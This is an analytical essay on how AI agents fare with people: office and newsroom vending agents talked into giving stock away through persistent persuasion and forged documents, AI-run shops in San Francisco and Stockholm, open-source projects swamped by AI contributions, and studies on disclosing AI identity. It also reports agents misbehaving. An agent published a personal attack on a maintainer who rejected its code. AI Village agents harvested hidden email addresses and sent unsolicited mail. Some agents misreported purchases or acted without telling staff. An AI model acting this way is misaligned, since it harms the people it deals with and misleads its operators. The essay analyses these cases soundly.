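A procedure like this does not require the agent to judge the customer's character. The agent looks up the cost whether the customer is honest, joking or trying to cheat, and flattery does not change the figure it finds. Payment in advance has a similar advantage, because the shop can no longer be stuck with a metal cube ordered by a customer who never meant to pay.

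The merchandise agent was also more successful than the manager. Many of its products made a decent profit, including some tungsten cubes, although Andon helped by buying a laser engraver. Anthropic partly credits the clear division of work, which let the shopkeeper concentrate on food and drink. Each agent had less to keep track of. The manager, by contrast, spent much of its time deciding again what the shopkeeper had already decided.

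These are Anthropic's judgements, not the results of a controlled test. The new models, tools, instructions and agents overlapped in time, and customers were putting less pressure on the shopkeeper by the end, so no one can reliably say how much each contributed to the improvement. The project eventually had machines in San Francisco, New York and London, so Anthropic and Andon could have made one change in one city and used the others for comparison.

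### The newsroom trial

In November 2025 the shop served customers from outside Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes a three-week trial in the paper's newsroom. The "machine" was a cabinet and a fridge with no locks or sensors. People were trusted to enter what they took on a touchscreen and pay for it, and the only safeguard was a makeshift camera. The agent started with $1,000.

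The newsroom tried a lone shopkeeper, then one with a manager. The agents had different powers in each of the project's set-ups:

| Set-up | Who decided on prices and discounts | Who decided on purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's office, lone agent | The shopkeeper | The shopkeeper, with Andon as wholesaler |
| Anthropic's office, team | The shopkeeper, with the manager's approval | The shopkeeper, after checking with a person |
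| Newsroom, lone agent | The shopkeeper | The shopkeeper, with a journalist's approval |
| Newsroom, with manager | The shopkeeper, under the manager | The shopkeeper, for orders up to $80 |

The lone agent ran on the same model as the original office shop. While only a few people could message it, it followed its rules and refused to buy a games console. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them sent it more than 140 messages and persuaded it to make everything free for two hours. Another used a false claim to get it to set every price to zero. The agent also bought a console, some wine and a live fish, and gave them away. It ended up more than $1,000 in the red, although the newspaper later returned the console.

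The number of customers probably mattered, because one customer who persuaded the agent could make the stock free for everyone. Suppose each person has a 2% chance of finding an argument that works. With 5 people, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. With 70 people, it is 1 − 0.98⁷⁰, or about 76%. So if a shop's agent can change prices for everybody, one persistent customer can be enough to cause a large loss, even if nearly all the others are honest.

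Human approval did not prevent the losses either. In this version, the journalist who stocked the machine had to approve purchases, so she presumably approved the console. But she was there to see what the agent would do, and a manager responsible for the shop's money would surely have been stricter.

After a week, the newsroom got the newer model and the AI manager. The manager ended the free offer, and for a while the shopkeeper turned down price cuts and special requests. Then a reporter produced forged documents. The shopkeeper told the manager that they looked like fraud, and the manager demanded confirmation from other people. Both reactions were sensible, but after the two agents discussed it further, the manager accepted the documents and everything was free again.

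Anthropic and Andon suggested that the shopkeeper lost track of its goals and rules because its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer safeguards than the versions it offers to the public. Unlike in the onion contract, where neither agent recognized a problem, both agents here recognized the problem and then gave in.

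Better fraud detection would therefore not have been enough. Demanding confirmation was a good procedure, but the agents were free to abandon it. An operator could instead build such a rule into the checkout software, so that no price could fall below cost unless a named person outside the chat agreed. The limit would then hold even if the agents changed their minds.

### Exploitation for fun and for profit

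These trials are weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would exploit a shop's agents. Anthropic had invited the journalists to attack the system, and its head of testing praised how well they did it. Its own employees were partly playing and partly looking for flaws. People generally feel little guilt about cheating machines, and these people also had permission. No one ran the same shop with a human shopkeeper behind the chat, so the trials cannot show whether people treated the agents worse than they would have treated a person.

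The amount at stake was also small. A loss of $1,000 spread over 70 journalists is about $14 each, and few people would forge documents for $14 worth of snacks unless they could also write a story about it.

The trials show how much an operator can lose when a customer exploits its agent (S in the break-even rule), but not what share of customers would be honest (p). Suppose a snack costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, and the shop would earn nothing if it stayed closed. An honest sale earns $1 and a free snack loses $2, so the shop breaks even if two thirds of its customers pay. If each dishonest customer can instead talk the agent into buying and giving away something worth $80, the shop needs 80 honest customers for every dishonest one, or about 99%, to break even. A low spending limit can therefore protect a shop more than a large improvement in its customers' honesty.

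Anthropic noticed that its employees grew tired of pressing the shopkeeper for deals, although they had partly moved on to other tricks. This makes the later results harder to interpret, because some of the improvement may have come from bored customers rather than better agents. The boredom is also only mildly reassuring, because many of the office customers seem to have done it for amusement, whereas players in the one-on-one games seemed to exploit machines mainly for the money. People looking for amusement will eventually stop, but someone who has found a way to buy gold below its market price, as a few employees tried to do, has good reason to continue.

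Newer agents may also be harder to fool, even if they still run a shop badly. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a trial in which about 25 journalists at *Fortune* magazine asked an Andon agent to buy supplies for a conference. One editor gave the agent a forged letter on hotel notepaper, and it rejected the request. But it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they were not. It also ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time.

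### A gift shop in San Francisco

In 2026 Andon moved from offices to the high street, where most customers have not been invited to attack the agents. In April it opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Lichtenberg reports that each of Andon's businesses has a lead agent that directs others, which handle buying, customer messages and deliveries.

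Customers have to pick up a telephone and ask Luna for prices. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes Luna quoting one visitor $28 for a mug. This arrangement gives every customer a chance to haggle. In Axios's *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, one man said he had come to test the system's limits. He tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie, without success. That is only one attempt, but the agent that ran the original office shop might well have given him a discount.

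The shop's more obvious problem is a lack of customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the local news site SFGATE, who found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon in September. The $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and sales brought in much less than the AI cost to run. Another reporter met a clerk who had seen two customers in the first hour of his shift. Neither had bought anything, though both took free pins and stickers. Luna had forecast a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU for *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that this was unlikely.

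Luna depends heavily on its staff. The clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI kept a checklist. When Luna asks him to check something in the back room, he sometimes ignores the request because it would leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also keeps asking him to remove an electrical cover that it mistakes for a loose coaster. The shop would run worse if he did exactly what Luna told him. Even so, he called it a "decent manager" that was flexible about time off. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* also reports that the staff are content.

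Workers can take advantage of flexibility. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months Luna responded with warnings and extra training but took no action under the worker's contract, having lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon's staff eventually told it to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon reviewed and carried out. According to SFGATE, the worker had also left their post and charged snacks to the shop's card.

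Lukas Petersson, one of Andon's founders, said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. One case isn't enough to tell whether the worker was taking advantage of a lenient AI manager or would have been late for any employer, but warnings without consequences give workers little reason to arrive on time.

The staff are also cooperating with people, not just with an AI. Andon is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, so they know that people back Luna's instructions. How much those people decide is disputed. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says that Luna makes most decisions without human input and consults a human "Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. SFGATE's reporter had the impression that people still had to approve everything.

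An ordinary shop with these results might already have closed. A staff member told Axios that the shop's backers would cover rent and running costs for three years so that the agent could learn without pressure to make a profit. The shop's survival is therefore no evidence that a shop like it could support itself. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon.

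### A café in Stockholm

Andon's café in Stockholm opened on 18 April 2026 with an agent called Mona in charge and human baristas at the counter. In its first weeks it had an estimated 50 to 80 customers a day, according to Qahwa World's *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (2026). By early May it had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026), much of the spending had gone on one-time setup costs, so there was still some hope that the finances would settle down.

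Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that by June, a screen on the café's wall showed 18,486 kronor left of 300,000, a loss of about 94%. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) found that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days. On many days, the cost of running the AI alone matched or exceeded the takings, leaving nothing for coffee, rent or staff.

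The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the early one counts customers and the later one counts sales, and one sale can serve several people. The drop is still large, which suggests that curiosity brought in many of the early visitors. Fading novelty helped the agents in the office shops because people stopped attacking them, but it seems to have led to fewer customers at the café.

Staff have spent much of their time making up for Mona's mistakes. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that on some days Mona ordered bread too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon again blamed the context window, since Mona forgot what it had ordered once the record no longer fit in it. Andon later replaced Mona's model, Google's Gemini, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The barista who spoke to Nextgov/FCW found that the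 new version checked stock much more closely, yet most of the menu was unavailable that day. Mona had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody was there to open the door.

Suppliers and officials have had to be patient as well. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When Mona notices a mistake, it often sends a supplier several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. Mona also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision.

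Willison considers this unethical because the suppliers and the police never agreed to take part in an experiment. He argues that a person should check anything an agent sends out that affects other people. That would reduce the autonomy Andon wants to test and the savings a business might hope for. But without such a check, the operator is free-riding too, because it saves the cost of a human reviewer while its suppliers do part of the reviewing unpaid.

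In September 2026, Andon opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to AI agents. One café's muddled orders are a small nuisance to suppliers, but if hundreds of agents sent mistaken orders and urgent corrections, suppliers would have good reason to charge for every change or to stop accepting orders from AI agents.

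## Volunteers who refuse to deal with AI agents

A supplier can charge extra for handling an agent's muddled orders, but volunteers usually charge nothing, so their main protection is to stop answering. This is refusal rather than exploitation, because they withhold only their own time and attention. The most visible cases involve the AI Village, whose agents emailed strangers, and open-source software, where anyone may propose changes and mostly unpaid maintainers review them.

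### What the AI Village asked of people

The AI Village is a public project in which several AI agents share a group chat and pursue goals that often need outside help. Willison writes that the non-profit Sage started it in April 2025 by giving four agents a computer and telling them to raise money for charity. The organisers rarely step in. According to an FAQ on the AI Village blog, they send one message to start each goal and perhaps one to four more in a 20-hour week.

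People helped the agents at first. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, an interview with the founder, reports that the agents raised $2,000 and organised an event in San Francisco that 23 people attended. The agents depended on people for anything that had to happen in person. They asked Schiavo to lead a live storytelling session, and she says that when she didn't reply straight away, they listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE".

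Emails to strangers did much worse. In October 2025, agents trying to reduce global poverty wrote to more than 50 non-governmental organisations and got no replies, according to AI Digest, which publishes the project's records. Some of those emails may have gone to spam folders, so the silence doesn't prove that anyone refused. But people who attend an event run by AI agents are probably curious about AI and, unlike the organisations, have chosen to take part.

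That December, the organisers asked ten agents to perform random acts of kindness, and said an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) summarises what followed, though a Claude model wrote the summary and it may contain errors. The agents sent thank-you emails to software developers, educators and craft bloggers. One agent found a way to get email addresses that people had hidden on their profiles at the code-hosting site GitHub. By Christmas Day the agents had counted 157 acts, but they had checked only that each email was sent. They had one confirmed warm reply, from a woman who runs a chair-caning business.

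Dan Abramov, a developer, told the agents that spamming people was not kindness. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop." Rob Pike, who co-designed the language Go, reacted angrily in public, as Gizmodo reported in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited Act of Kindness*.

If each of the 157 emails took a minute to read, they took less than three hours of strangers' time in total, so lost time can't be the main reason for the anger. Willison argues that a thank-you note from an AI system can't feel meaningful. People value thanks partly because someone took the trouble to write, and nobody had done that for these emails.

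The organisers then barred the agents from emailing anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents had already started preparing contributions to open-source projects instead, which would have shifted the burden from email recipients to project maintainers. The organisers barred those too within the hour. Someone who had contacted the agents suggested a web form where people could ask for help, and the agents built one. The organisers had not approved it by the end of the week, so it provides no evidence of how many people would have used it.

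The project has kept growing, and Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports 27 agents running eight hours a day. On the project's first anniversary, one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, posted a public appeal for donations to Doctors Without Borders, which readers could easily ignore. But the project's rules don't apply to agents run by other people. In September 2026, Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* reproduced two emails he had received that month. One sender described itself as an autonomous agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10.

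### A rejected contribution to Matplotlib

People propose changes to open-source software through pull requests. A maintainer reads the code, may ask for corrections, and then merges it into the project or closes the request. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun opened a pull request at Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for AI agents that can act through their own online accounts. Willison (2026) recounts that the pull request offered a minor speed improvement that the project had listed as a "good first issue", and that the maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the request.

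Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, gives two reasons for rejecting the agent's code. Matplotlib required a human to be involved in every new code contribution, to limit the work for its volunteers, and it had reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than it would have taken him to make it, because he wanted a new programmer to learn from it and perhaps stay. If an agent did the task, the project would get the code without gaining a future contributor. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth merging anyway.

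The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name. He spent hours that day writing a reply, and about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. Turning down a pull request normally takes a few minutes, but if an agent retaliates, the maintainer may lose hours and face public criticism. If maintainers come to expect this, they have more reason to keep all agents out from the start than to consider each request on its merits.

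The agent's anonymous operator later said they had set it up as a "social experiment" and had not told it to attack anyone. When the agent reported comments on its pull requests, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. Its instructions included "Don't stand down". Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a human was pretending to be an AI at 5%. In support of the first possibility, he found that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the post 8 hours into that period. These are one person's estimates, and nobody can check the operator's account.

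### What project policies forbid

Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now bars bots and agents from opening issues or pull requests and from commenting. People may use AI to understand the existing code or get ideas, but not to solve problems they couldn't solve without it. They must say in each pull request whether they used AI. Maintainers close AI-generated pull requests for beginners' tasks. The guide cites the core developers' limited capacity as a reason for rejecting low-value AI contributions.

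Other projects set different limits. NumPy's *AI Policy* allows contributors to the numerical computing library to submit AI-generated code if they disclose it and can explain it themselves, but forbids them to have AI write their comments or descriptions. silx's *Policy on generative AI* follows NumPy's but also forbids AI on easy tasks, for the reason Shambaugh gave. The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* bars contributions by agents from all of the organisation's repositories and gives maintainers a standard reply for suspected violations.

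All four of these projects allow some involvement of AI, but each wants a person who understands the contribution and can answer for it. At NumPy, an operator can meet this requirement by personally checking the work and handling the discussion.

But the policies depend heavily on honesty. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs in phones, cars, televisions and many other devices, had already tried a similar approach with people who reported security flaws. According to LWN's coverage of a talk by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, these people had to declare any use of AI on a form. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used AI. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but the reports kept coming.

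### curl runs short of attention

curl used to pay a reward, called a bug bounty, for reports of genuine vulnerabilities. During 2025 the project received a growing number of worthless AI-generated reports, and it stopped paying at the end of January 2026. In March it returned to HackerOne, a website for handling such reports, but without the rewards.

The worthless reports largely disappeared. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that almost every report now involved AI and that most were very good. Maintainers confirmed a vulnerability in about 15–16% of the reports, at least as high as the 2024 rate, and many others described ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate. Ending the bounty may have driven away people hoping for easy money, but AI tools were also improving, so the change in quality can't be attributed to the bounty decision alone.

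Better reports did not make the maintainers' lives easier. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). On one day that month it received 18, as many as in two months two years earlier. Maintainers can dismiss a careless report quickly, but they have to investigate a long and credible one properly. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that his wife had expressed concern about his working hours for the first time.

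Stenberg (2026), in *curl summer of bliss*, then announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with paid support contracts. The pause applied equally to people who had used AI and people who had found a flaw by hand. When a project can't deal with all the requests it receives, honest human contributors can lose access too.

The pause went well for the maintainers. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) says the team felt relieved within days and recalls only one report sent to his private address, which he ignored. He could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited. At May's rate, more than 30 reports would have come in during July, and the team feared they would all arrive when it reopened. Only seven arrived in the first week, one of which described a new vulnerability, and the rate was still low a week later. The slowdown may have had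 little to do with the pause, but other security teams Stenberg served on had not seen a similar one.

### Cheap questions and expensive answers

GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes the underlying problem as an imbalance of effort, because AI has made it much easier to produce a contribution but not to review one. GitHub adds that most contributors act in good faith, and the problem can arise without anyone behaving badly.

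In a hypothetical example, a small project's volunteers have 120 minutes a day for reviews. Each review takes 20 minutes, so they can do six a day. People send four requests a day. Then three operators each set up an agent that sends four more, bringing the daily total to 16. The backlog now grows by 10 requests a day and reaches 300 after 30 days. Reviewing those would take 100 hours, or 50 days of the volunteers' review time, even if no new requests arrived.

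If the volunteers pick requests at random, a quarter of their reviews go to people, so people get 1.5 reviews a day instead of four. If each request costs an operator 10 cents to produce, the 12 from agents cost $1.20 a day, while reviewing them takes four hours, worth $240 at $60 an hour.

This is a social dilemma among the operators. Each gains a little from sending one more request, but it gives volunteers more work and makes everyone else wait longer. An operator who sends fewer requests gains little, because the others' agents use up the time saved. Even useful requests can cause the problem. A 20-minute review that saves the project two hours is worth doing, but the volunteers can't do 16 of them in two hours.

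### Comparing the remedies

Projects can limit who asks, limit how often they ask, make asking cost more, or pay for more answers. The table shows these remedies applied to the same project.

| Rule | People's requests reviewed per day | Agents' requests reviewed per day | Daily growth in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Volunteers close every agent request by hand, at 2 minutes each | 4 | 0 | 0 |
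| One open request per agent, with people's requests first | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Operators check the requests and send only 3 a day, which take 10 minutes each to review | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| The project pays for 200 more minutes of review, at $200 a day | 4 | 12 | 0 |

A ban that looks effective with three agents stops working as the number of agents grows. With 30, volunteers would need 240 minutes a day to close 120 requests, twice the time they have. Opt-in contact avoids this because an agent cannot send anything until someone invites it. The AI Village's email rule works this way, and curl's closed form did much the same for a month. But people seldom invite help they don't know they need, such as a warning about a security flaw that nobody on the project has noticed.

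Limiting requests keeps some of that help. Matplotlib, which bars agents, asks first-time contributors to wait until maintainers have dealt with one pull request before opening another. If a project that admits agents applied the same limit to them, a slow review would delay an agent's next request instead of lengthening the queue. An operator with 50 accounts could still have 50 pull requests open at once, so the limit has to apply to each operator rather than each account. That is hard to enforce when operators can create new accounts, as curl found when banned users came back under new names.

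That is one argument for a named responsible person. Another is that this person must spend time reading, understanding and defending every request, so asking takes effort again. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to operators who are liable for what the agents do. Such rules might have restrained the operator of MJ Rathbun, who had little to lose by leaving the agent unsupervised. But checking identities takes work too, and it could drive away human volunteers who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

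Paying reviewers is the only remedy in the table that gets every request answered. The money could come from companies that rely on the software or from a fee of about $20 per agent request, perhaps refunded if the request proves useful. curl's experience suggests that companies may be hard to persuade. Paying customers kept their access to the maintainers throughout July, yet the pause brought in no new ones. Stenberg concludes that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have been free-riding, since a company gets curl's security fixes whether or not it pays. Even with funding, a project can't quickly add another person who knows the code well enough to judge a difficult report. A bounty that pays the people who submit requests, as curl's did, also encourages more requests.

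For most projects, a limit per operator combined with a responsible person seems the best place to start. This takes little effort and doesn't require maintainers to guess whether AI wrote something. Unlike maintainers, strangers who get email from agents haven't offered to review anything, so agents should write only to people who have agreed to hear from them.

### Why projects should stay open to useful contributions

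A project loses almost nothing by refusing to give an agent a beginner's task, but refusing a security report can leave a dangerous flaw in place. Even before curl's bug bounty ended, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections in curl, according to a news report quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries in early testing. Attackers can use the same tools, so a project that refuses these reports may learn of its flaws after attackers do.

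curl's later record supports this. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in the release planned for 14 October. The team had brought the release forward by a few weeks because one report revealed a significant flaw. Since almost all reports to curl now involve AI, a permanent ban would probably have kept some of those flaws from the maintainers.

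Maintainers can also make useful contributions easier to accept. Saffron (2025), in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome*, finds AI-built prototypes helpful for showing an idea, but advises maintainers to limit the time they spend on a first look at any large change. ezyang (2026), another maintainer, suggests that when a contribution is basically sound and needs only mechanical corrections, the maintainer should take it over and have a coding agent finish it. This avoids the rounds of comments that take up much of a review. A project short of money can set a budget for the agent and spend it on the most promising contributions.

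This helps only after someone has decided which contributions are promising, and that decision still takes a maintainer's attention. Large projects can spread the work among more people. Axios reports that maintainers of smaller projects, who have fewer resources, fear becoming the next target. Smaller projects may need strict limits for longer, even if that means turning away some good work.

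## Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

People have a good claim to know whether they are dealing with a person or a program, but operators of AI agents have a reason not to tell them. The machine penalty depends on what people believe about their partner, so an agent that passes as human can avoid it. A similar problem arose at curl, where the maintainers asked people to declare any use of AI and most soon stopped admitting to it.

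### What an honest label costs

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues measured how much less people cooperate when told that their partner is a bot, in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (2019). They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Half of the people played with a bot and half with another person. In each group, the researchers told some players the truth about their partner and told the others the opposite. This let them separate how well the bots played from how people reacted to being told that their partner was a bot.

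The bots used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives some lapses and punishes a partner who keeps defecting. Ignoring what players had been told, they cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with humans. But believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about 10 percentage points. If that drop was the same for both kinds of partner, these figures and the group sizes imply roughly the following rates:

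| Actual partner | Players told "human" | Players told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Bot | 51% | 41% |
| Human | 46% | 36% |

Bots presented as human therefore got more cooperation than humans presented as human, while bots identified as bots got less. The identified bots caught up only towards the end, because cooperation between humans declined over the rounds while cooperation with bots held steady.

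Labelling a partner as a bot made no clear difference to cooperation in the first round. In the second and third rounds, people became less likely to cooperate with a supposed bot than with a supposed human that had made the same moves. This gap lasted for the rest of the game, so experience with a cooperative bot did not remove it.

The S++ algorithm may have helped to prolong the penalty. It starts by aiming for the payoff from mutual cooperation and lowers that target when it earns less. The target fell further when people knew S++ was a bot, and with a lower target it tries less often to establish cooperation. The algorithm's behavior can't be the whole explanation, since humans whom the researchers labelled as bots also got less cooperation.

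Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues gave another 190 people the label along with advice that players tend to be better off if they treat the bot as if it were human. These people cooperated no more than those who had not received the advice. The advice was probably sound, since players who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more, but operators evidently can't rely on such advice to offset the label's effect.

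### Letting ChatGPT decide

Unlike S++, many AI agents act for a client. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, with 2,905 people who were mostly similar to the British population in age, gender and education. In each pair, an early version of ChatGPT could decide for one player, but both players kept their own winnings.

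The experiment had three versions. In the first, ChatGPT took over from the player at random half the time. In the second, the player chose whether to delegate, and the partner could respond differently to a human and to ChatGPT. In the third, the player also chose, but the partner could not tell whether the player or ChatGPT had decided.

Participants played five games, including versions of the Trust game, the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 units of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In the coordination game, both players try to pick the same planet from a list of five. The table combines the two versions in which people knew who had decided.

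| Decision | Towards a human | Towards ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Returned to a partner who had trusted them, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offered in the Ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Chance is unlikely to explain any of these differences, but most are modest. Dvorak and colleagues combined the decisions into an index of how much those decisions contributed to the players' earnings. The index fell from 0.69 with humans to 0.65 with ChatGPT, a drop equal to about a fifth of the usual variation between people.

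Distrust seems to have mattered more here than in the one-on-one games run by Karpus and colleagues. The largest gap between ChatGPT and people was in participants' willingness to trust them, and participants rated ChatGPT less trustworthy and less cooperative. They also returned about 8% less after ChatGPT had trusted them than after a person had, which distrust cannot explain. The drop was far smaller than among the American responders who faced an AI, perhaps because a real person would receive the money in this study.

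When people could not tell who had decided, they treated their partner like a human. This is surprising, because they expected others to delegate, and others did so 41% of the time. With visible delegation, the index was 0.71 towards people who decided for themselves and 0.63 towards people who delegated. Someone who allowed for both possibilities in proportion would have scored about

0.59 × 0.71 + 0.41 × 0.63 ≈ 0.68,

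but the actual figure was 0.71. People who delegated in secret seem to have received the full benefit of being taken for human.

The experiment may exaggerate the downside of disclosure. When delegation was visible, each participant stated what they would do with a human and what they would do with ChatGPT. Asking for both answers draws attention to the difference between human and AI, and may suggest that the answers should differ. A customer who sees a label on a chat window does not make this comparison.

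People also delegated more when nobody could see them do it. They handed over 41% of their decisions instead of 38%, and considered hidden delegation slightly more appropriate. Dvorak and colleagues suggest that some people foresaw the penalty and avoided it. The increase was small, though, and many people delegated openly despite the penalty.

### Who pays when agents trade for people

The prisoner's dilemma in this experiment shows who bears the cost of disclosure. Two cooperators got 5 units each, and two defectors got 3 each. A player who defected on a cooperator got 8 and left the cooperator with 1. ChatGPT always cooperated. Applying the cooperation rates in the table above gives these average results for a client and the person on the other side:

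| Who decides for the client | Client | Other person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client | 4.4 | 4.4 | 8.7 |
| ChatGPT, when the other person thinks it is the client | 3.2 | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| ChatGPT, when the other person knows | 3.0 | 6.5 | 9.5 |

The client loses about 0.3 units by disclosing that its agent is an AI, but the other person gains about 0.2 of those units, so most of the loss is a transfer. The client loses far more, about 1.1 units, by using an agent that cooperates unconditionally. Hiding that such an agent is an AI would address only the smaller loss.

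In a competitive market, even the smaller disadvantage of disclosure gives people a reason to hide their agents. If two sellers use equally good agents and only one admits it, buyers treat that seller worse and may take their business to the other. Each seller gains by hiding its agent, but if they all do, buyers may suspect everyone, including sellers who answer their own messages. This is a social dilemma among sellers, and a disclosure rule that applies to all of them removes the advantage of hiding.

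Such suspicion did not appear in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues. But participants got no feedback between games, so they could not learn from having been deceived. In a real market, people would also tell each other about their experiences.

### Good conduct credited to the wrong partner

Hiding that an agent is an AI can keep it from earning a good reputation. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, tested this in a game where people choose whom to trust. A "selector" has 10 points and can keep them or invest them with one of two candidates. The investment triples to 30 points, and the chosen candidate returns part of it. Before choosing, the selector can send each candidate a question and read the replies.

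In the first study, some groups had only human players. Others had five human selectors, five human candidates and five bots running on GPT-4o, and nobody told the people that bots were present. The selectors met different combinations of candidates from round to round, so they could learn what candidates were generally like but could not build a relationship with any one of them.

The bots returned 19.1 points on average, and the human candidates 11.4. The bots were also recognisable, because their messages were about two and a half times as long as the humans'. Even so, selectors invested with humans and bots about equally often. They expected a bot to return only around 13.7 points.

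The selectors' predictions of what humans would return got worse over time. At first they expected 11.8 points from human candidates, who returned 12.9. By the last round they expected 13.7, but the humans returned only 9.7, less than the selectors had invested. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the selectors credited the bots' generous returns to the humans. The selectors did not know which kind of candidate those returns came from, so they raised their expectations of everyone.

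In the second study, all the people knew that some candidates might be bots, but only half of the groups saw an icon that identified them. In the groups with icons, selectors chose humans 59% of the time in the first two rounds, but only 42% of the time in the last five. Selectors with icons also made better choices, falling short of the best available payoff by an average of 2.7 points per round, compared with 3.9 without icons.

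Each condition had only 15 groups, and the early penalty and its later reversal were both only narrowly statistically significant. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the same overall pattern from a larger set of three experiments with 975 people.

Showing the icon reduced a bot's earnings at first but raised them later. Without it, a bot competing with a human won about half of the investments and kept 11.1 of the 30 points each time it won, averaging 5.5 points overall. With the icon, it won 41% in the first two rounds, averaging 4.4 points, and 58% in the last five, averaging 6.3. The gains from about three of the later rounds make up for the loss in the first two. An operator that hides that its agents are AI to avoid early losses may therefore give up larger gains later.

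This weakens the case for concealment, but only where people can learn and have a reason to choose the agent. The selectors made money by finding trustworthy partners, so labels helped them overcome their distrust. In a prisoner's dilemma, people can instead recognise a cooperative bot and exploit it, which may be why the penalty in the experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues lasted for 50 rounds. Agents that meet people only once may also face the early penalty each time, unless people apply what they have learned from other agents.

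### What European law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Providers are companies or other bodies that develop these systems, or have them developed, and bring them to the market or into use under their own name. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Older systems had until 2 December to comply with a separate rule on marking AI-generated content, but got no extra time to comply with the duty to inform people.

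The duty has two exceptions. Providers need not tell people that they are dealing with an AI when this is already obvious to someone reasonably well-informed, observant and careful. The other exception covers systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, such as an undercover AI agent. It does not cover services the public uses to report crimes. Neither exception applies merely because a company's agents would do better if customers took them for human.

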